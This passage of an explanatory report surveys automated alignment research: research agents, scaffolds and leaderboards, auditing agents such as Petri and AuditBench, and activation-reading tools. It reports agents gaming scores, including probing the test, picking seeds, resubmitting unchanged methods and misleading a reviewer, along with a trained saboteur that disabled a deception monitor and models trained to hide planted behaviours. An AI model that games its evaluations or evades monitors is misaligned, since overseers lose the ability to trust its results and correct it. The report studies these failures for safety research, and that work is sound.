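Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favored the agents. The humans spent far fewer hours and were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so they chose their methods using the same test that produced the final score. Some of the 0.97 could therefore come from luck or a close fit to that test.

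The ideas were mostly easy to follow, and some came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. One method estimated how likely each of the weak teacher's labels was to be wrong, combined that estimate with the strong model's prediction, and retrained the student on the corrected labels, reaching 0.78. Another kept only the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the strong model already grouped similar texts, and reached 0.75.

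Tests on new material are better evidence than the headline score. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' chat methods to mathematics and coding tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It depended heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

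The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was the label-correcting method, which had scored 0.78, so the trial is little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. They suspect they elicited the model's preferences badly, since they only asked it to pick answer A or B in a single word. The agents' success on a small model has not yet led to a demonstrated improvement in a commercial one, though one failed trial doesn't show that such methods cannot work in a large model.

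### Prescribed and free workflows

While building the system, Wen and colleagues tried making the agents follow a fixed routine: propose ideas, make a plan, write the code, run a quick test, run the full training, analyse the results and repeat. The agents did worse with this routine than without it. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, agents following the routine still made a plan and went on to a full training run. Agents that were free to choose their own steps first ran a small experiment to test the assumption, and started the full training only if the assumption held.

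Two other attempts to organise the search failed in similar ways. In one, Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas before the experiments began. Many of them sounded good but did not work, and the agents had less freedom to change course after early failures. The other attempt picked and mutated ideas by score alone. If a run fails because of a bad learning rate, its low score makes the whole idea look useless, whereas an agent that reads the training log can correct the rate and try again.

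These findings come from development logs. Wen and colleagues did not repeat them at full scale and give no figures comparing fixed and free workflows. They had better evidence on starting points, which they tested with two teams of nine agents. Agents without separate starting points soon converged on a few similar ideas. According to Anthropic, this team still reached almost triple the human baseline, but fell well short of the team with separate starting points.

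If the finding about workflows holds up, it weakens the case for improving alignment research by writing down how alignment researchers work. The free agents relied on Claude's general ability to plan experiments and read results, so a better general model would probably help them more than a better routine. A3 does not contradict this, since nobody has compared its pipeline with free agents on the same task.

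### A scaffold that asks for write-ups

The August system addresses the same kind of problem as A3, on a larger scale. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train small open models out of ten bad behaviours: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, violating privacy, concealing uncertainty, complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks), obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection), and exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking).

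An earlier version had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and said that the methods preserved general capability. The current version says they "largely" preserve it. All ten failures already have public benchmarks, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the most dangerous errors to occur where no such measure exists.

A run begins with four librarian agents, which search the literature and write a shared survey. Each entry explains one method in enough detail for somebody to reproduce it. Five research agents then work on the same failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeat a loop:

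1. The agent reads the survey and the leaderboard, searches the web and ranks a few possible methods.
2. It writes a mini-paper about its first choice, explaining the training objective, the data and why the method should work. The scaffold freezes this text before any result exists, so the agent cannot change its reasoning afterwards to suit the outcome.
3. Monitoring agents check the code. They reject a method if it uses benchmark data, learns from the output of Claude or any larger model, or differs from what the mini-paper describes.
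4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate evaluator tests the trained model and returns the scores, which go to a shared forum and the leaderboard.

Each pass through the loop is a fresh session, and the agent keeps track of earlier attempts in a memory file. The agent has more structure than the April agents had but can still choose almost any training method. Chen and colleagues did not test whether agents would do better without the loop.

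### How the August score works

Each failure has three to five benchmarks that the agents try to improve. For each one, the evaluator calculates the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the target model's score before training, and the optimum is 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* fractions. The following example uses invented numbers to show why this matters.

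| Benchmark | Baseline | Method A: new score | Method A: closed | Method B: new score | Method B: closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0 |

Method B has the higher ordinary average, 0.60 against 0.42. The geometric mean gives method A the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.40, and gives method B zero because it had no effect on the third benchmark. An agent therefore cannot win by solving the easy benchmarks and ignoring the hard one.

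Chen and colleagues tested teams without this pressure. A team that worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap there. Its method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made results worse on a third (−11.9%). Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also produced almost no average gain on the benchmarks they had not seen.

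### Did the repairs carry over?

The agents had to satisfy several benchmarks, and they found improvements for all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The evaluator also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

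The hidden benchmarks differ from the visible ones to varying degrees. For hallucination, the hidden test is a different dataset. For prompt injection, it puts the model in a different setting, where it uses tools. For power seeking, it is more games from a benchmark whose scores the agents were already trying to improve. Chen and colleagues required each hidden test to involve the same mechanism as the visible ones, so the tests don't show whether a model that stops lying under pressure would still lie when instructed to.

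Chen and colleagues also tested the models with Petri, an automated tool that holds long conversations with a model to draw out bad behaviour. The trained models did better on almost every failure and length of conversation, but a higher place on the leaderboard did not always mean better behaviour in these conversations. On deception, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the leaderboard brought this down to 5.4, while the winning method scored 5.7. One of the weakest methods slightly improved the benchmarks but raised the deception score to 8.1. Chen and colleagues ran this comparison for only two failures, with four methods each, so it is still unclear whether the later stages of the search add much.

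### The human researchers

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 training methods for seven of the ten failures. Each person had published on at least one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven failures, and the agents overtook the humans after 6.4 hours on average.

The humans wrote proposals for the research team to implement and never saw how their ideas performed, whereas the agents could try something, read the score and adjust. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores makes it look better than it is. Some human ideas scored zero because they damaged the model's general abilities, which a second attempt might have fixed. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.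 They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

The size of the agents' advantage on deception depends heavily on which methods are compared. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, counting only the best method from each run, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. The agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both centered on training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. The agent also added matched pairs of true and false statements so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything.

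Chen and colleagues then gave thirty runs a human idea each as a starting point, and these did about as well as thirty runs without one. Both groups had read the same literature, so the agents without a human idea were still building on human work. In a further test on jailbreaks, five agents that each started from a different human idea did no better than a team without any. They explored more widely at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods as they settled on the same approach. This result is hard to reconcile with the April study, where separate starting points helped a lot. One possible but untested explanation is that the literature on jailbreaks already points to a few strong methods, while the literature on weak-to-strong training does not.

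### Which parts of the scaffold helped

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the scaffold and reran the search on sycophancy. Each row below shows the best score among the first 150 methods in one run.

| Condition | Forum | Literature survey | Internet | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scaffold | Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| Forum removed | No | Yes | Yes | 17.1% |
| Internet removed | Yes | Yes | No | 29.4% |
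| Internet and survey removed | Yes | No | No | 20.7% |

Removing the forum lowered the score by about six points, and removing the survey lowered it by nearly nine, comparing the two runs without internet access. The run that lost only internet access scored highest, but it would be odd if web access really made agents worse by six points, which is about as much as the forum appears to help. Chen and colleagues say that repeating a condition produces larger differences than these, so the figures are suggestive at best. They are also nearly all the evidence on how much each part of such a scaffold contributes.

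A second set of runs kept the same scaffold but restricted the training methods. Agents that could use only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, closed at most 6.0% of the gap on sycophancy, while the unrestricted agents closed 26.4% over their full run. When Chen and colleagues also allowed training that makes a model match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, the figure rose from 4.5% to 18.7%. These are also single runs, but the differences are much larger. They suggest that using only supervised fine-tuning could substantially limit A3's gains, although A3 did reduce sycophancy considerably on a different model and a different test.

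The agents seldom used this freedom to try anything very new. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a published technique. Much of what the scaffold provided was therefore a quick way to find, combine and test published ideas.

### Cheating on the score

All these results depend on the agents improving the target model and not just its score. The April agents found several ways to raise only the score, none of which the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made the exercise pointless. Some worked out correct labels by changing a single prediction and watching whether the score went up. Others tried many random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that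 start a training run, and kept the one that happened to score best. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions would not have helped much, because the hacks disappeared only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

The August scaffold closes some of these routes. Agents hand in a trained model and never see the test questions, and the operating system stops them from reading the hidden data. After the runs, Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to search the agents' records, including their written reasoning. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it had built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan (some cases fit more than one category). Only one flagged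 method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods reported.

The 2.4% figure counts only the cases the monitors detected. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases, so the same model did the research and judged whether that research was honest. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of the cheating, because this model's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of later models.

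Other runs suggest the problem gets worse when the score is noisy. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, Arcadia Impact's alignment team describes fleets of four to six Claude agents with a similar leaderboard. In one run, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, which an AI judge scored. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because the agents had worked out that the judge was inconsistent and kept resubmitting the same text. The researchers asked for better science, but the agents kept pursuing the score. One agent returned to real research after a restart, but went back to chasing points after it lost first place.

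In the team's most successful run, the score was broken because the first submissions already got top marks. The task was to hide a behaviour in a model so that later training would not remove it. Since the agents could not raise their score, they invented harder tests of their own and used them to find a method that worked. A repeat of the run went similarly. This is a small sample, but a leaderboard may both help agents learn from one another and lead them to stop doing research. The August agents start a fresh session for every method, which might make that less likely, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

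### Larger and stronger target models

In most of the August experiments, a strong model trained much weaker ones. Developers would eventually want today's model to help align its stronger successor. Chen and colleagues tried a mild form of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The two models score close together on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 156 and 158. The early version had been through some alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process.

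Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method, which made its job closer to A3's. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best one, with about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public sources, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score across the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

That is close, given how little data was used. However, Sonnet 5 chose its winner with Petri, the tool that also provided the final score. The comparison also covers only ten failures, while Anthropic's full process has to deal with many others. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning that frontier models go through on other tasks.

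Such a search can go wrong when the easiest way to look safer is to refuse more requests, as it was in two week-long runs on open models with 32 and 72 billion weights. The agents again worked on ten kinds of harm at once. On the smaller model, the best acceptable method scored 21.6, while a method that scored 48.0 failed because it made the model refuse harmless requests. The evaluator rejected 73 methods in that run, 69 of which had this fault. Chen and colleagues had expected the problem and built in a test for it, but there would be no test for a side effect that nobody expects.

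### What the capability check covers

The main August experiments also tested whether training damaged general ability. The evaluator gave every trained model 300 questions from MMLU (general knowledge), 200 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 200 from IFEval (following exact instructions). It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these benchmarks lay entirely below the untrained model's.

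With so few questions, the intervals are wide, and a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 points before the evaluator rejected it. The reported methods lowered IFEval scores for all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them, and the method for reward hacking lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points. The check rules out a collapse in these abilities but not a smaller decline.

The check was not designed to detect spillover. It rejects only drops in performance, so a method that made the target model much better at mathematics would pass. It also tests the wrong model for detecting spillover. If a scaffold makes Claude a better alignment researcher, the concern is what else Claude can do with it, and a small Qwen model's score on school mathematics doesn't measure that. A3's limit on capability losses has the same gap.

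These projects did not change the researching model's weights, so they could not have made Claude itself more capable through transfer. The only parts specific to alignment were the scaffold's briefings, safety benchmarks and literature survey. Its forum, leaderboard, code storage and isolated evaluator would suit many kinds of machine-learning research. It would take a separate experiment to test whether the scaffold could produce similar gains with another goal.

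Estimating the spillover ratio *k* would also require a better measure of what the scaffold adds to alignment research. The sycophancy runs come closest, since they compare the same Claude model with and without parts of the scaffold. But none of them replaces the whole scaffold with a competent general-purpose one, and the measured differences are smaller than the noise between runs.

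## Experiments with auditing agents and specialised tools

Auditing a finished model for hidden problems gives researchers a cleaner way to measure what a specialised tool adds. To test auditors, one team trains a flaw into a model, and other people or AI agents try to identify it. The first team knows the answer, so it can score every attempt. If the auditor is an agent, the team can run it many times from the same starting point, with and without the tool. The difference between the two success rates is what the tool adds for that agent.

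Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) explains that human auditors are poorly suited to this comparison because anyone who has already played an auditing game knows its answer, auditors vary in skill, and there are too few experts for meaningful statistics.

### Three agents for three jobs

Anthropic's investigator agent looks for a flaw in a target model without being told what the flaw is. It can chat with the target, search the target's training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which examine activations (the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text). Anthropic tested the agent on a model with a secret goal, and human teams had investigated the same model earlier.

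A single investigator found the goal 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and it tended to stick with an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings in an outer loop, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so pooling did about as well as making four independent attempts and always picking out the right answer. The method isn't specific to alignment and should help with any search in which a right answer is easier to recognise than to find.

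The evaluation agent receives a description of a behaviour and builds a test of how often a model shows it. In 88% of runs, its test correctly distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person has to read many suspicious transcripts to confirm them. A reader of the announcement complained that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous flaws: deliberately poor research, and code written only to pass the tests.

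Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to finding the secret goal. However, it developed and tested the investigator on the same game, so the success rates may be inflated.

### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) turned this kind of probing into a public tool, and its first release included tests of 14 frontier models. A person writes seed instructions, each describing a scenario, and an auditor model acts out the scenario with the target model. According to Anthropic, the auditor can set the target's system message, invent tools and make up their results, write the opening words of the target's reply, or go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores each transcript on fixed scales. The person then reads the most interesting transcripts and revises the scenarios.

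The human therefore decides what to look for, and the models set up the environments and read the results. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a version developed with the UK AI Security Institute's red team, includes over 170 seeds.

Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, generates tests for a behavioural trait the user chooses. It needs no examples with known correct labels. According to IT Brief Australia, Petri provides broad coverage, while Bloom examines specific behaviours in more depth.

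In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested how much a Petri-based audit would find. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless versions for comparison. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitors AI outputs for deception. The model stopped the crashes by making the detection functions return empty lists.

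Petri ran about 700 seed instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor who examined the results classified all five models correctly within two hours. On its own, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the system lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report and a set of average scores. Many of the other transcripts showed milder misbehaviour, including some from the harmless models. Picking out a few incriminating documents from thousands is a general skill, so a better base model might fix this weakness without any new auditing tool.

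### Thirteen toolkits compared

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools systematically in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most replies, while others are harder to trigger. For example, one model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

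The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of these models confessed when questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts and those trained on documents on 51%. The researchers therefore added a second round of training to discourage confession, in a mild and a strict version. The mild version used only examples of good concealment, while the strict one also penalised examples of confession. This produced 56 models from fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two levels of concealment.

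The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. After a fixed amount of work, it submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if an AI grader judged any of them a match. The researchers ran each toolkit 16 times on each target model. The table shows some of the results, averaged over all the targets.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
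|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | Has the target continue raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with helper | Has the target write the user's message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | Forces the target's reply to begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three, without helper | As above, but the agent writes each input itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
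| Petri summaries | Gives the agent reports on 50 suspicious conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Alters the target's activations to push it toward honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second copy of Claude Haiku 4.5. It writes 20 or 100 varied inputs for the technique, runs the target on all of them and returns the results together. The three techniques added nothing when the agent wrote the inputs itself, but added between 16 and 23 percentage points when the helper wrote them. Most of the measured gain therefore came from a scaffold that tried many inputs at once.

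Tools that read or alter activations did less well. On the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and given mild concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets with strict concealment training, they lowered it by three or four points. They did help with some individual models. For example, one document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent detected this in one of 16 runs with only chat and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into labelled features. However, the agent detected it in 15 runs when it used text completion with the helper.

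How much a tool helps depends heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw. Text completion with the helper found 86.6% of the behaviours in document-trained models with mild concealment, which makes sense because those models learned the behaviour from raw text. On models trained on conversations with strict concealment, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than plain chat. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles a future frontier model with a real flaw, so ranking the tools by the averages in the table could give the wrong order for such a model.

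### Why good evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator agent, by running each one on fixed inputs and having another model judge whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, which the paper calls the tool-to-agent gap.

This is partly because agents made poor use of their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. When agents had prefilling, they often forced the target to begin with words it would probably have produced anyway.

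Tools could also distract agents from better methods. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with only chat, and in half of those runs they followed up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that had little to do with the planted flaws. Petri's standard seeds mostly concern opportunities for sabotage, so this was partly a mismatch between the tool and the test. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, which the agents then pursued.

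In other cases the agents saw the right evidence and misread it. One model became more and more peppy as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but the agents took it for sycophancy. Another model cheats at programming by hardcoding test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never looked for the cheating.

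A developer who tests a tool alone may therefore greatly overestimate its value. Testers measuring spillover also need to test the agent and tool together, because a tool that looks useful for a hazardous task may do little for an agent that cannot use it well.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) studies agents that try to explain models' natural behaviour. In its system, CHIVE, one model reads a target model's replies to a large set of prompts, mostly from real user conversations, and flags anything unexpected. An investigator agent then edits the prompt, collects new replies and measures whether the behaviour changes. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars.

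In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a short function with parameters named "max" and "min", and in 26 of 30 replies it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 replies, so the original names had apparently caused it.

These experiments tested interpretability tools. A predictor agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15. Some predictors could also query a tool up to five times. The tool was either a sparse autoencoder or one of two kinds of model trained to describe activations or answer questions about them.

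None of the tools improved the predictions on either of the two target models. Karvonen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the predictor and got similar results with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help.

The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the conversation available to the predictor already contained both. The predictor needed evidence of whether one caused the other, yet for edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly stated such a cause only 0.6% of the time. The tools sometimes helped the predictor and sometimes misled it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

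This test covers only part of what people want from interpretability. The tools could only read activations, because a tool that changed them could come close to running the experiment. Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. Karvonen and colleagues say that Anthropic uses such tools on harder questions, such as whether a model knew its clean-up code was concealing misbehaviour. Those states may be easier to read from activations, but the researchers are not encouraged by the tools' failure on simple behaviours with checkable causes.

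CHIVE's investigators learned a good deal by changing the prompt and rerunning the model. They needed only access to the model and 5 to 15 experiments per behaviour.

### What else the tools are good for

A code sandbox, where an agent can write and run programs, helps with almost any technical project, including hacking and capability research. Pooling the findings of many agents is useful almost as widely. The July 2025 investigator's search program would work on any large collection of text, but it helps auditors only if they have access to the target's training data.

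Petri is more specialised, but a user can change its purpose by rewriting the seeds and the judge's scoring rules. A company could use it to test whether a chatbot handles refunds properly, and an attacker could use it to search for situations in which a model's safeguards fail, which is close to what an auditor does. Attackers can also use prefilling and text completion. These techniques help auditors get around training that teaches a model to withhold information, and for some models that information includes dangerous instructions. An attacker can extract only information the model already contains, and only if the developer allows this kind of access or has released the weights.

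Tools that read activations have fewer other uses. They cannot help an agent break into a server or plan a laboratory experiment, but they might help developers improve their products. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes an agent that takes a doctor's feedback on a medical model's diagnosis, chooses among interpretability and editing methods, and adjusts the model's internal features so that the model handles similar cases better. A developer with no interest in safety could use the same approach to make a model more capable.

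This ranking is based on what the tools do, because none of these experiments gave them to an agent with a harmful or commercial goal. If it is right, the largest gains in *AuditBench* came from a method with many other uses, generating many inputs automatically. The tools with the fewest other uses gave small, unreliable gains there and none in CHIVE, and a low spillover ratio is worth little when a tool barely improves alignment research.

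### Whether stronger models still need the tools

Better base models could either reduce or increase a tool's value. A stronger agent might think of writing 100 varied prompts by itself, which would make the helper in *AuditBench* redundant. But interpretability tools would become more valuable if the agent were also better at spotting the one useful line in a long list of activation features. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the choice of scaffold may matter less as agents improve, but they tested only one investigator model.

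Results over time suggest, at most, that stronger models benefit less from interpretability tools. The tools were key to Anthropic's investigator in July 2025 but added nothing for three of the strongest models available in August 2026. However, the task also changed from discovering an unknown, planted flaw to judging a proposed cause of a natural behaviour. Either difference in the task could explain the change in results, even if model improvements had no effect.

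A direct test of whether the tools stay useful as base models improve would be to run an older and a newer investigator on the same *AuditBench* models, with and without each tool. Suppose the newer investigator succeeded 60% of the time with chat alone. If a tool raised that to 62%, better base models would have made it nearly useless, but if the rate rose to 85%, the tool would still be valuable. None of the studies here ran this comparison, but other researchers could, because the models and the agent's code are public.

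### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. *AuditBench* cites earlier work showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internals. A flaw that developed gradually over long, varied training might be more diffuse. But planted flaws may instead be harder to find, because the researchers trained these models not to confess, whereas Gemma did not hide its mistake about the function.

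The auditor in these games also knows that the model has a flaw, which it would not know in practice. Every *AuditBench* model has a planted flaw, and the agent always submits ten guesses, so the success rate doesn't measure how often it would accuse a sound model. Treutlein and colleagues did include two harmless models. Their human auditor thought it less than 50% likely that either was a saboteur, but still found some worrying behaviour in them.

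An agent gets no credit for discovering a real flaw other than the planted one, and *AuditBench* contained such a flaw. After the first round of experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI rater search 11,060 investigation transcripts for anything they had not planted. It found that some models continued past their own answers and invented the user's next message. A narrower check found this in 20.3% of sampled transcripts. The cause was a mistake in the training data for strict concealment, so the researchers corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Once asked to look, a model could recognise the flaw easily, without special access to activations.

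A model that recognises an audit and behaves well until it is over would be much harder to catch. Tools that read activations might help most here, because the model's replies would not reveal the problem. Neither *AuditBench* nor the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues deliberately included such a model. Treutlein and colleagues leave these models to future work, and their saboteurs did not deliberately try to evade the audit.

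## Models supplied with or trained on alignment data

Language models may invent references when asked about obscure parts of alignment research. Demski wanted safety researchers to train away this fault, among others, with detailed corrections. A simpler remedy is to give the model relevant texts each time it answers, without changing its weights. Developers have also trained models for single tasks, such as describing another model's activations or predicting which research idea will work.

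### Giving a chatbot the literature

Alignment researchers publish in many places, which makes the field hard for newcomers to survey. For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues gathered alignment writing into a dataset of about 89 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They used it to map the field, which was growing quickly and developing several subfields. They also trained a classifier to recognise alignment articles.

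The team behind AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, updated the dataset and built a chatbot on it. As the team explains in *AI Safety Chatbot*, the system uses retrieval:

1. A program collects articles from chosen sources and stores their text in a database.
2. It cuts each article into chunks of a fixed size.
3. It stores each chunk with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. Chunks about similar things get similar vectors.
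4. When a user asks a question, the program finds the chunks whose meaning is closest to it.
5. It pastes those chunks into a prompt, with instructions on how to structure the answer and cite sources.
6. A language model writes the answer and links its claims to the original articles.

A common way to compare two vectors of length 1 is to multiply them number by number and add the results. If vectors had only two numbers and a question's vector were (0.8, 0.6), a chunk at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 and a chunk at (0.96, −0.28) would score 0.60, so the program would choose the first. Real vectors usually have hundreds of numbers or more, but the calculation is the same. The score measures whether a passage is on the right subject, not whether it is correct. The team warned that its prototype could give inaccurate answers even with citations.

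User feedback on the chatbot consists of a few forum comments. One user suspected it was out of date because it did not know some recent websites. Another was excited about getting summaries of obscure forum posts. *Introducing AlignmentSearch*, which described an earlier version, asked users to report wrong answers through a form. The later team kept logs but had no automatic way to find complaints in them. In 2024, one developer said the chatbot still ran on GPT-3.5 and that he expected it to be useful at first mainly for looking up existing knowledge.

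All of this evidence is anecdotal and concerns models that are now several generations old. The team did not report how often the chatbot was right, or whether it did better than the same model without the database. At that point the team was only considering fine-tuning a model on human-written answers. A dedicated database probably matters less now that agents can search the literature themselves, as the librarian agents did in the August 2026 experiments on automated research.

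### Training a model to read activations

Some of the activation-reading tools that failed to help in the CHIVE experiments were language models fine-tuned for the job. The basic method is LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, the training data consist of activations, questions and answers. A commercial language model writes a prompt that gives the target model an attribute, such as a persona, and a question about that attribute with the correct answer. The researchers run the target on the prompt and record its activations. A second model then receives the activations and the question, and learns to produce the answer.

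Earlier methods inserted activations into a model that had never seen such input in training. LatentQA avoids this by training its reader models on activations, but they may not work well on activations or questions unlike those in the training data.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to make the method more general. Their reader is a copy of the target model with a small trainable add-on. Its prompt contains placeholders, and the researchers add an activation from the target at each one:

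new state = *h* + |*h*| × (*v* / |*v*|)

Here *h* is the reader's internal state at the placeholder, *v* is the activation from the target, and the bars mean length. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 200, the formula shrinks *v* to length 10 before adding it, so activations from different sources have a similar strength.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the reader on three tasks, with about a million examples in all. It answered questions about hidden instructions, using the LatentQA data; answered yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review was positive; and predicted the words just before or after a passage from the passage's activations alone, which needs no human labels. Training took the equivalent of 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for a model with 8 billion weights, and it took 90 hours on a newer processor for one with 70 billion.

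They then tested the readers on models fine-tuned to keep secrets. One group of target models gave hints about a word but had learned never to say it. The reader named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In a second test, the target followed coded instructions without admitting it, and the reader recovered them 59% of the time, against 52%. Across four auditing tasks, the readers matched or beat every earlier interpretability method. On one task, a method that needs no access to activations did better than the readers. It worked best when the target had to continue the user's message from a phrase such as "The secret is".

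Broader training improved the readers' results. With the total held at 400,000 examples, a mixture that included the word-prediction task beat one without it on most tests, and training on the full million did best overall. But the readers seldom express uncertainty and often guess wrong. Their answers also don't show whether they interpreted an activation or only reconstructed the surrounding text and answered from that. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by training models on facts about fictional people and giving the readers activations from a prompt that contained only a name. Accuracy rose from about 5% for untrained open models to about 14% with the full training, so the readers recovered some information that was not in the text.

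*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction as an obstacle to evaluating these models. It criticizes the LatentQA conversations and the word-prediction task, and proposes better conversations, activations from several layers and a stronger injection. Its authors expect the largest gains from a better task that needs no labels.

### Explanations without an answer key

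Natural language autoencoders take this approach further. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained two models together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. A description scores higher the closer the reconstruction is to the original, so training doesn't require known correct descriptions.

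The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

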